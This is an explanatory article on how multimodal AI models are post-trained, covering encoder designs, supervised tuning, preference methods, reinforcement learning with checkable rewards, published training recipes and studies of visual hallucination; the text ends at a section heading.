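# Aligning multimodal models: post-training across text, images, audio and video

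## What is post-training in a model that takes text, images and sound?

A multimodal model is an AI model that accepts more than one type of input, or modality, such as text, photographs, recordings or video, and usually answers in text or speech. Most contain a language model, the kind of network that runs a text chatbot, plus components that convert pictures and sound into a form the language model can process. Developers build them in two broad phases. In pretraining, the network learns from very large collections of text, images and sometimes audio, mostly by predicting the next piece of text. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model behaves. It uses example answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, and problems whose answers a program can check.

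Pretraining alone does not produce an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A network that has only learned to continue documents may respond to a question with more questions, because some web pages are lists of questions. If the question comes with a photo, the network may write a caption instead of an answer.

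### From photo to answer

A user might photograph a box of painkillers whose label gives a limit of six tablets in 24 hours, and ask how many are allowed per day. Qwen3-VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose parameters are free to download, has the typical design for handling such a request. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) describes three modules: an encoder, a connector and a language model.

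The encoder divides the photo into small square patches and converts them into vectors, lists of numbers that describe each patch and its surroundings. The Qwen team started with SigLIP-2, an existing image encoder with about 400 million parameters in the default version, and trained it further to handle photos of different sizes.

The language model cannot use these vectors directly. It represents each token, which in text is a word or fragment of a word, as a vector of a fixed length. The connector maps the encoder's output into the same space as these token vectors. In Qwen3-VL, the connector is a small two-layer network that merges each 2×2 block of neighbouring image vectors into one visual token, so a 40 by 40 grid of vectors would become 400 tokens. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, which preserves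 fine detail alongside more abstract information. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used a simpler connector, a single matrix, in the early open model LLaVA.

The language model then receives the visual tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the model use information from earlier positions when it processes a given position, so it can process the words of the question using information from the patches that show the dosage. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

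An audio encoder processes sound in the same way. Qwen takes video as groups of frames, each preceded by a timestamp written as ordinary text.

### Late fusion, early fusion and no encoder

Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) write in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* that the dominant way to build a multimodal model is to pretrain the encoders and the text model separately, then join them with a connector. This is usually called late fusion. The alternative is to train on several modalities from the beginning. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) distinguishes the two only by timing. It defines late fusion as continuing the pretraining of a text model on multimodal data, and early fusion, or native multimodal pretraining, as the special case in which multimodal training starts at the first step.

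*More Than Seeing* (2026) describes native pretraining as training a single network from scratch on documents in which images and text alternate. The training objective counts errors only on text tokens, so the network learns to use images to predict words but never has to predict the images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) argues that late fusion limits what a model can do with visual signals by forcing them into an existing language space, whereas joint training from the start lets visual and language representations develop together.

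Authors use these labels differently. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts models by where in the network the modalities meet. It puts Qwen3-VL in a middle category, "mid-fusion", because the model injects image features into deeper layers, and it counts the model as native. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* lists Qwen3-VL among the stitched-together models. The papers also classify Kimi K2.5 differently, one as early fusion and the other as mid-fusion. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's claim that a model is "natively multimodal" unless the developer explains which sense is meant.

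A natively trained multimodal model can still use a separate encoder. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the whole Gemma 4 family is natively multimodal, but most of the models have a separate vision encoder of 150 or 550 million parameters, which is frozen during pretraining. The exception is the 12-billion-parameter model, Gemma 4 12B, which has no encoder. A single matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters converts each patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a vector for the language model, and the patch's coordinates are added to indicate its position in the image. For sound, the model splits the raw waveform into 40-millisecond chunks of 640 samples and projects them in the same way. Google left out the encoders because they add delay and fragment memory, according to its developer guide for the model.

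Some part of the network still has to do the encoder's work, and Harwath and colleagues looked for it in Gemma 4 12B. They fed the model 1,000 speech recordings, each with a neutral sentence and a plain gradient image. Then they swapped in other text and real photos, and measured how much the model's internal representation of the speech changed at each of its 48 layers. Through layer 12 it barely changed, with similarity staying well above 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical. After that, similarity fell gradually. The first quarter of the network therefore processes speech almost independently of the text and image next to it, much as a separate encoder would. In a further test on 1,142 questions that need both a picture and a recording, they processed each modality in isolation through the early layers and only then merged them. Accuracy was the same as with joint processing from the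 start. Gemma 4 12B thus seems to have an encoder that it learned during training.

These differences determine what feedback can change during post-training. *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a recipe may update only the connector, small added modules, the language model, the encoder, or everything. Liu and colleagues kept LLaVA's encoder frozen throughout. With the encoder frozen, training can teach the model to make better use of the vectors that represent the medicine box, but it cannot change those vectors. An encoder-free model has no such separation, so an update to its early layers also changes how it processes pixels and sound.

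### Two meanings of alignment

The literature uses "alignment" for two quite different things. The first is the technical task of matching the representations of images or sounds with those of text. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (Han, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of five classic challenges of multimodal machine learning, along with representation, translation, fusion and co-learning. Qwen's first training stage is called "Vision-Language Alignment" in this sense. In that stage the team trains only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar data.

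The second meaning concerns behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues call a model aligned when it acts in accordance with the user's intention, including explicit instructions and implicit expectations such as staying truthful. Liu and colleagues use both meanings in one paper. They call the training of LLaVA's connector "feature alignment" and describe their goal as an assistant "aligned with human intent". A model can be aligned in the first sense but not the second, for instance if it recognises every word on the medicine box but responds with a product description. Here, "alignment" without a qualifier has the second meaning.

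Developers commonly want a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the three aims adopted by Ouyang and colleagues. For a multimodal model, honesty includes faithfulness to the input. The answer should depend on the image, recording or video and be supported by it, a property known as grounding. The best-known failure of grounding is hallucination, in which the model states something about the input that the input does not contain. In the painkiller example, a helpful answer gives a number and a time period, and to be faithful that number must be six, the figure on this label, even if many similar products allow eight. Safety becomes a concern if the user shows the same photo and asks how many tablets would kill someone. For Gemma 4, Google DeepMind says it aims to prevent content including sexual material involving children, instructions for causing real-world harm, hate speech and harassment.

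### Learning from example answers

The border between pretraining and post-training is not always clear. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open family of text models, defines post-training as a collection of techniques that includes instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and other kinds of finetuning. Qwen starts post-training after four stages of pretraining, but the third stage already contains instruction-following data for agents. A stage's purpose is therefore a better guide to how to classify it than the format of its data. Inkling, an encoder-free model from Thinking Machines, follows the usual order of pretraining on text, images, audio and video, then supervised training on example answers, then reinforcement learning. Raschka notes that reinforcement learning took most of the post-training compute.

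Supervised training on example answers is called instruction tuning. Each example contains a request and a good answer to it. Let $x_t$ stand for the text of the request, $x_m$ for the other input (here the photo), and $y$ for the answer, made up of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$. The model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns the answer a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x_m, x_t)$. Training adjusts the parameters to minimise the supervised loss:

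$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x_m,\,x_t,\,y)} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta\left(y_i \mid y_{<i},\, x_m,\, x_t\right)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before token $i$. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to each token of the example answer, given the photo, the question and the answer so far. This is next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but the data is different and only the answer's tokens count towards the loss.

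### Learning from preferences

Writing good answers takes skill and time. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. Each judgement yields a preference pair, which consists of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same request. When another AI model makes the judgement instead of a person, the method is called AI feedback, but the mathematics is the same.

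Developers can use these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes the photo, the question and an answer, and returns a single score $r_\phi(x_m, x_t, y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters. They often make it from a copy of the instruction-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs one number. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

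Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then trains the main model to produce answers that score well. Ouyang and colleagues established this method with InstructGPT, a text-only model. Forty contractors wrote demonstrations for supervised training, which used about 13,000 prompts. They also ranked competing outputs for 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. The reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts, without human labels. Ouyang and colleagues state that this procedure aligns a model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

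In the multimodal version the objective is:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x_m,\,x_t),\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r_\phi(x_m, x_t, y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big( \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_m, x_t) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_m, x_t) \big)$$

The first term is the average score of the answers that the model itself generates. The second is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy from the end of instruction tuning. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it. A reward model is accurate only for answers similar to the ones in its training data, so the penalty keeps the main model close to answers that can be scored reliably. The penalty also preserves some variety, since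 without it the model could learn to produce only a single high-scoring answer.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For any reward, the best possible model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. They then ran this relationship backwards. If a reward determines the best model, a model also implies a reward, namely $\beta$ times the logarithm of its probability for an answer divided by the reference model's probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given request. That last term is far too expensive to compute. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two scores, and in the difference it cancels. What remains is a loss that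 developers can compute directly from preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x_m,\,x_t,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_m, x_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x_m, x_t)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_m, x_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x_m, x_t)} \right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both fractions equal one and the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get more weight. In the painkiller case, $y_w$ might be an answer that gives the six tablets on the label, and $y_l$ an equally fluent one that gives eight. DPO doesn't sample new answers during training,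 so in practice it resembles supervised training on pairs.

### Learning from checkable answers

For some requests, a program can check the answer, so nobody has to judge it. Examples are the number on the medicine box, the result of a geometry problem and the value of a bar in a chart. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* introduced as a named final stage of training, uses these checks to set the reward. In its simplest form, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known correct one and 0 otherwise. *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* describes a common addition for multimodal models, which is a second, smaller check that the response follows the required format, for example by keeping the reasoning and the final answer separate.

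A reward of 0 or 1 says nothing about whether the model did better than could be expected on that particular question. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in InstructGPT, estimates the expected score with an additional network, which is typically about as large as the model in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model generates a group of $G$ answers to the same request, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation. With $r_i$ as the reward for answer $y_i$ to the request $(x_m, x_t)$, the advantage of that answer is:

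$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model answers the painkiller question eight times, and two of the eight answers give six tablets. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage. It applies the same advantage to every token in an answer, limits the size of each change, and again includes a KL penalty. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the comparison provides no training signal. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) explains.

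RLVR and GRPO often appear together, but RLVR specifies where the reward comes from, while GRPO specifies how to train the model with it. GRPO can therefore be used without RLVR. *DeepSeekMath* used it with a trained reward model that scored 64 answers per question, and a developer can also use it with a reward model that scores whether a description fits a photo.

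## What steps do published recipes put a multimodal model through?

Most published recipes build on visual instruction tuning, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023 with LLaVA. They built the model from two pretrained parts, the CLIP image encoder and the language model Vicuna. Their main problem was a shortage of examples in which someone asks about an image and gets a good answer. Captioned images were plentiful but these examples were not, so they had a text-only model write them.

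### Dialogues written without the picture

The images came from COCO, a public collection of photos with captions and boxes drawn around the objects. Liu and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that accepted only text, so for each photo they gave it the captions and a list of objects with the coordinates of their boxes. One photo showed people loading luggage into a car in an underground garage. For this photo, GPT-4 wrote a conversation about visible details such as the type of vehicle, a long description of the scene, and a question about the difficulties the people face, which takes some reasoning to answer. It wrote the answers as if the assistant were looking at the photo. People wrote only a few samples, to show GPT-4 the format. The final set had 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 descriptions and 77,000 reasoning questions.

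Generating examples this way is cheap, but they can be no more accurate than the captions and boxes GPT-4 is given. If the caption of a photo reads "a medicine box on a kitchen table", GPT-4 cannot write a correct question and answer about the dose on the label. If it adds a plausible detail anyway, LLaVA learns to state details the photo may not show.

Liu and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, they updated only the connector, using 595,000 captioned images. Each image was paired with a request to describe it briefly, and the original caption served as the answer. In the second stage, they kept the encoder frozen and trained the connector and the language model together for three passes over the 158,000 GPT-4 examples.

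The researchers tested LLaVA on 90 questions about 30 photos. GPT-4, again working from descriptions of the photos without seeing them, rated LLaVA's answers against its own. LLaVA scored 21.5 without instruction tuning, 73.8 after tuning on the conversations only, and 85.1 after tuning on all three types of data. The gain is large enough to be convincing, although GPT-4 would miss any error that the descriptions didn't expose. Skipping the caption stage lowered accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, from 90.9% to 85.8%.

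LLaVA still made basic mistakes. Liu and colleagues showed it a picture of a fridge containing yogurt and strawberries and asked whether there was strawberry-flavoured yogurt. It answered yes, recognising both items but not how they were related.

Developers still use data from this line of work. *LoopVL* (2026) describes a model whose supervised training includes the 665,000-example mix from LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5. That mix makes up only 0.55 billion of 16.81 billion tokens.

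### Which parts stay frozen, and why

A new connector starts with random parameters. If developers trained all the parts at once, the language model would receive noise instead of an image, and the resulting errors would change the parameters of both the language model and the encoder in useless ways. Xiaomi gives this reason for training the connector alone at first in its *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025). It trained the connector of MiMo-VL, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of captioned images, then the encoder and connector on 167 billion tokens, and then the whole model on 1.4 trillion. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was a hundred times smaller once training included the language model. LLaVA's learning rate fell by the same factor between its two stages.

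Developers disagree about whether to train the encoder or freeze it. Freezing saves computation and prevents training on a small dataset from damaging features that the encoder learned from a much larger one. Google DeepMind keeps the encoders of Gemma 4 frozen during pretraining, while Alibaba and Xiaomi train theirs along with the rest of the model. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes the results of published ablations (tests that change or remove one component) as mixed. In its own experiment, further training of Gemma 4's vision encoder greatly improved results on multimodal tasks. This suggests that further training can improve even a good encoder, though the result may not hold for an assistant, because EmbeddingGemma 2 converts inputs into vectors for search and doesn't answer questions.

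### Why text-only examples stay in the mix

Training a language model on images changes the same parameters that store its knowledge of text, which can damage its language skills as early as pretraining. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) cite two examples in *Apertus 1.5*. Lu and colleagues (2024) saw their model forget language skills during joint training on images and text, and kept at least 70% text in the data to limit this. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops Kimi K2.5, saw the model's text performance drop as soon as training included images, then recover only gradually. When Xu and colleagues added images and audio to Apertus, a family of fully open models from Swiss public institutions, they kept about 60% text in the data for the smaller model and 55% for the larger.

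Developers mix text-only conversations into instruction tuning to preserve the model's general language and conversational ability while it learns to follow instructions about images, according to *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models*. LaVIN, one of the models in the survey, combines text-only and image examples in each small training batch. Without the text-only examples, a model may get worse at ordinary conversation and lose some of its trained refusals.

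Another reason Xiaomi included text is that most of the available visual reasoning problems are at school level, whereas text-only mathematics data goes up to university and competition problems. Training only on problems with pictures might therefore leave out hard problems entirely.

The balance between text and multimodal training depends on the length of answers as well as the proportion of examples. If every token counts equally in the loss, long text answers dominate short answers about images, but if every example counts equally, each token of a long answer has little effect. For Qwen3-VL, Qwen switched from weighting every example equally to weighting based on the square root of length. In the usual form of this weighting, an answer four times as long counts twice as much. Qwen reports that the change improved multimodal performance without harming text performance.

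### Qwen3-VL from start to finish

Alibaba post-trained Qwen3-VL with supervised tuning, then distillation, then reinforcement learning. The supervised data has about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text only and the rest with images or video. Supervised tuning takes two passes. The first limits each example to 32,000 tokens, and the second raises the limit to 256,000, enough for a manual of several hundred pages or a two-hour video. Older Qwen models filtered out questions whose answers were hard to verify, and scored the remaining answers for correctness, helpfulness and proper use of the visual information.

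Alibaba releases some versions of Qwen3-VL that answer directly and others, called thinking models, that write out their reasoning first. It trains the thinking models on a separate set of long worked solutions, about half of them text only. For this set, Alibaba gave the mathematics problems to a language model without their pictures and threw out every problem it solved. This filter would remove a question about the medicine box if the limit of six tablets were already in the question's text.

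In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher". The student first trains on answers that the teacher wrote. It then writes its own answers, and the training compares the two models' probabilities for the next token at every position. A common form of this second loss, known as on-policy distillation, is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big( \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \big)$$

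Here $x$ is the whole request and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. Because the student writes the answers, it gets corrections in the situations its own mistakes lead to. It also gets a signal at every token, whereas a simple correctness reward gives one number for the whole answer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which covers the text models underlying Qwen3-VL, reports that for small models the method takes only a tenth of the GPU hours of the full training process.

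Qwen trained Qwen3-VL on text alone in this distillation step, updating the language model, and reports significant gains in reasoning about both text and images. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar step after supervised tuning for Qwen3-Omni, which also handles speech.

The reinforcement learning starts with problems that a program can check, in mathematics, coding, logic, visual puzzles and locating objects in images. To select them, Qwen had an early version of its largest model answer each multimodal question 16 times, and dropped the questions it never got right. This left about 30,000 questions. Before training each model, the team also removed the questions that model already answered correctly more than 90% of the time. Each batch mixes text and image tasks in a fixed ratio, which Qwen chose through preliminary experiments but does not publish.

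A second round covers everyday tasks such as describing pictures and reading documents. Programs check whatever can be verified automatically, including an answer's format, and a judge model scores the rest against a reference answer. This round is also meant to correct false assumptions that supervised tuning has strengthened. Qwen includes hard-to-read clocks and unexpected numbers of objects. A medicine label with an unusually low limit would be a similar test, because a model that assumes the typical limit will get it wrong.

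### Where other recipes depart from this order

Xiaomi's pipeline looks shorter because it counts supervised tuning as the last stage of pretraining. That stage uses 550 billion tokens, including long documents, videos and reasoning examples. Post-training is then a single round of reinforcement learning that combines checkable rewards with human preferences and covers text, images and video at the same time. The visual reasoning part has 80,000 problems, again excluding those a model could solve from the text alone. For locating objects, the reward depends on how well the predicted box overlaps with the correct one, or on whether a predicted point falls inside it. The algorithm is a variant of GRPO that updates the model only on answers from its current version, which Xiaomi chose for stability.

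Xiaomi found that tasks trained together interfered with one another because they differed in difficulty and in how answer length changed during training. The company still considers the mixed approach beneficial overall, but says that steady improvement on all tasks at once remains difficult.

Its later models keep the mixture. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning and distillation in large batches of agent tasks, some of them multimodal. A software component keeps each batch close to a chosen proportion of tasks. Without it, batches would fill with whichever tasks finished first, and slow tasks could easily be underrepresented.

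ByteDance repeats the supervised step when training Seed1.5-VL. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an initial round of supervised tuning that prepares the model for reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the developers use the improved model's answers to a range of prompts as training data for a better supervised model, then repeat the process. The supervised data trains the model to produce both concise answers and long reasoning. According to the survey, the rewards come from human preferences and from programs or models that verify answers.

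Google DeepMind says Gemma 4 follows the previous generation's approach, with the addition of a thinking mode. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distillation from a large instruction-tuned teacher, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards from models trained on human feedback, from running code, and from known answers to mathematics problems. The Gemma 4 report gives neither data sizes nor the proportions of text to images. Google DeepMind also included examples that encourage the model to attribute claims to the material it is given, express uncertainty, and decline when appropriate. The company reports better factuality scores with no loss on other measures, but gives no figures.

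Apertus 1.5, from October 2026, is among the newest open models with a full account of its training. Before training, a separate program converts each block of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 131,072 codes. The model processes these codes like new words, without an image encoder during training. Post-training consists of supervised tuning, a second supervised stage for long inputs, RLVR, DPO, and, for the smaller model only, a final stage based on a published charter of principles. The supervised stages use text, images and audio, RLVR uses text and images, and the DPO and charter stages use only text.

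Apertus therefore learns its preferences and principles without any images. If a user sends a photo of the medicine box and asks for a lethal dose, the model must apply what it learned from written requests to respond well. Experiments on safety training test how well models do this.

Two further reports show that the order of steps varies. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) splits supervised tuning into two stages and adds the multimodal data in the second. The answers come from one of the developer's own stronger models. *WeMM-Ecom* (2026), about a model for shopping on the Chinese app WeChat, goes straight to on-policy distillation with 499,998 prompts. Its developers keep only prompts on which the teacher outperforms the student. They then merge the parameters of several models and finish with GRPO on 30,976 prompts, keeping those where some sampled answers earn higher rewards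 than others.

| Model | Order of steps | Source of reward | Data and mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.5-VL (2025) | Supervised tuning, then reinforcement learning, repeated | Human preferences; verifiers | Concise answers and long reasoning in the supervised data |
| MiMo-VL (2025) | Supervised tuning at the end of pretraining, then one round of reinforcement learning | Programs; human preferences | 550 billion supervised tokens; 80,000 visual reasoning problems; text, images and video together |
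| Qwen3-VL (2025) | Supervised tuning, distillation, reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on general tasks | Programs; judge models with reference answers | 1.2 million supervised examples, one third text; distillation on text only; about 30,000 reasoning questions, text and images together |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | Similar to Gemma 3: distillation, then reinforcement learning | For Gemma 3: human feedback, code execution, known answers | No sizes or proportions stated |
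| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | Supervised tuning, long-input tuning, RLVR, DPO, charter stage (smaller model only) | Programs; preference pairs scored by a judge model | Text, images and audio in supervised tuning; text and images in RLVR; text only afterwards |
| WeMM-Ecom (2026) | Distillation, merging, GRPO | Not compared here | 499,998 distillation prompts; 30,976 for GRPO |

All six models learn to imitate good answers, from a dataset or directly from a teacher, before reinforcement learning begins. Much of this material comes from other models. Reinforcement learning uses few, carefully selected questions. Qwen uses 30,000, about as many as InstructGPT did in 2022. The number of questions is a poor measure of computation, because a model writes many answers to each one. LoopVL's supervised dataset has nearly 3,000 times as many tokens as its reinforcement learning dataset, which has only about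 6 million. That figure excludes the tokens the model generates during training.

The recipes differ most clearly in how much they separate skills. Xiaomi trains reasoning, perception and preferences in one round, while Alibaba has one round for reasoning and another for general tasks. Xu and colleagues go further and leave images out of the preference stages. All three have a reinforcement learning stage that combines text and image tasks.

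### Which choices have evidence behind them

An ablation is most useful when it changes only one choice. LLaVA's caption stage and its mix of example types were each supported by this kind of test, though on a small model from 2023. Xiaomi reports that long reasoning examples in the later stages of pretraining kept improving MiMo-VL, with no sign of levelling off. Some of the reasoning skills credited to reinforcement learning may therefore have been present before it began.

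Xu and colleagues compared two versions of the same family of image-to-token converters on 350 images. They chose the newer one, which needs a quarter as many tokens per image but reproduces images less accurately, with the largest losses on charts, medical images and documents. Small print on a medicine box, for example, could be lost. If the tokens no longer distinguish a six from an eight, feedback on the model's answers cannot teach it to read the label.

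They also cite a controlled study of pretraining order, which found that training on uncaptioned images before captioned ones can improve image understanding on most groups of tests. This supports a choice made well before post-training. For the later steps, the evidence is often just a developer's statement that a step helped, as with Qwen's distillation on text.

### Can text-only tuning activate visual skills?

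Qwen's distillation already relies on skills learned from text carrying over to images. A stronger version removes images from supervised tuning completely. Researchers associate this approach with Kimi K2.5, a model of about a trillion parameters that, as An and colleagues describe it, passes images through a dedicated encoder into a shared language model. Text-only tuning could plausibly work only if the model already has visual skills, because text cannot teach it to recognise a digit on a label. Tuning on text can still teach the model to follow requests, plan and reason, and it might then apply those habits to what it learned about images in pretraining.

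*Mage-VL* (2026) tested the idea on a different model. Its developers took the model after it had trained on images, replaced the usual visual instruction tuning with high-quality reasoning examples in text, and then applied reinforcement learning with images. They compared this with a standard recipe that kept visual instruction tuning. Across 24 image benchmarks, the version tuned on text had the higher average, at 54.28%. It reached its best result after 2,175 steps of reinforcement learning, against 4,415 for the standard recipe.

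This is good evidence that a model can skip images in the supervised step and still do well on visual tasks. It does not show that text is better than images, because the text examples were chosen for their reasoning, so the two recipes differed in more than the use of images. A fairer comparison would use the same reasoning problems with and without images. The model also saw images both before and after the text-only step, so the result is not evidence about training on text throughout.

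*MidTool* (2026) is a smaller test, also inspired by Kimi K2.5. Its developers trained Qwen3-4B, a text model, first on image examples and then on text-only tool use, without any examples of using a tool on an image. On a benchmark of visual tool use, they saw what they call an early signal that tool use may transfer to images, though they describe the experiment as exploratory. They also had to write part of the benchmark's evaluation software themselves, because only some of it had been released.

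Neither experiment examined Kimi K2.5, so Moonshot's explanation of its model's visual skills still needs an independent check. The MidTool experiment also points to a likely limit, since many of the visual tasks required the model to write image-processing code, and failures often occurred at that step.

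## What makes aligning a multimodal model harder than aligning a text-only one?

A multimodal model can answer a question about a photo using the photo or its language prior, meaning what it would answer from the text alone. Training scores the final text, which often looks the same either way. For example, if most medicine labels list eight tablets, a model that answers "eight" without reading the label will usually be right.

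*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains why ordinary supervised training does little to prevent this. The best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it, but only by the amount of information the image adds once the question is known. In the notation used earlier, this gap is:

$$H(y \mid x_t) - H(y \mid x_t, x_m)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty about the answer. If nine in ten labels in the training data are "eight" and the tenth is "six", the gap is less than half of what it would be if the labels were evenly split. More data of the same kind does not widen it. The paper tested five commercial models on questions from ten domains without showing them the images. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of the five models answered correctly. The accuracy gained from seeing the image ranged from 1.2 percentage points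 in one domain to 77.3 in another, so some training questions reward using the image far more than others.

### How often the prior overrules the image

To see whether a model relies on the image or on its prior knowledge, researchers need images in which the two disagree. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) generated 554 pairs of pictures for *CounterCount*. One picture in each pair shows a familiar subject as it normally looks, and the other changes the number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, answered multiple-choice questions about the number of parts, with extended reasoning switched off. Their average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%.

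When the models got an altered picture wrong, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. They gave the usual number more often when a part had been removed (about two thirds of pictures) than when one had been added (22–36%).

The "language" in "language prior" is slightly misleading here. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, the results hardly changed, so the models must have recognised the subject in the picture and then recalled its usual number of parts. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 4.3 points, as did warning the models that some images had been edited.

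Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, studied what tips the balance, mainly with WHOOPS, a collection of pictures that defy common sense. One shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where a model would expect a parrot. They kept only the items on which a model gave the expected answer when it had no image. Eleven open models then preferred the answer in the picture in 64–82% of cases. Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the images or added noise, and fitted this equation:

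$$\log \frac{P(\text{image wins})}{P(\text{prior wins})} = a \log \tau - b\,s + c$$

Here $\tau$ is the clarity of the image and $s$ is how strongly the model prefers the expected answer when it has no image. The constants $a$ and $b$ measure how much each matters, and $c$ sets the baseline. Both effects were clear in ten of the eleven models, but the equation explains only 3–10% of the variation between cases, so it can't predict which label a model will misreport.

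They also tested Xiaomi's MiMo-VL before and after its round of reinforcement learning. It followed the image in about 77% of conflicts before and 78–79% after, so that round barely changed how often the image prevailed over prior expectations, at least for this model.

### Objects that are not in the picture

Researchers first studied this failure in image captions. A model commits object hallucination when it mentions an object that the image does not contain. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced a measure called CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with those that people have labelled or described in the same image. It has two versions:

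$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

Suppose a model describes the photo of the medicine box in three sentences that mention six objects, one of them a glass of water that isn't there. Then $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/6 (17%) and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1/3 (33%).

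*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that a model can lower its CHAIR score by writing shorter captions, and that the score changes with the wording of the instruction. The paper proposed a test called POPE, which consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects that are present. The other half are about absent objects, chosen at random, from the most common objects, or from objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. The last method, called adversarial, targets the prior most directly. An example would be asking about a fork when the image shows a laid table without one.

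*Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a version of POPE with 27,000 questions, from 500 images in each of three datasets. A model that always says yes gets 50% of them right. Its recall (the share of present objects it confirms) is 100%, so POPE also reports precision (the share of yes answers that are correct).

Both tests are useful for finding invented objects, but they don't measure grounding in general. A model that correctly reports a medicine box and then misstates the dose would pass both. Answering POPE's questions also takes little visual detail. Vankadaru and DuTell cite a study in which models could still answer them after losing three quarters of the image tokens.

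### Taking the image away

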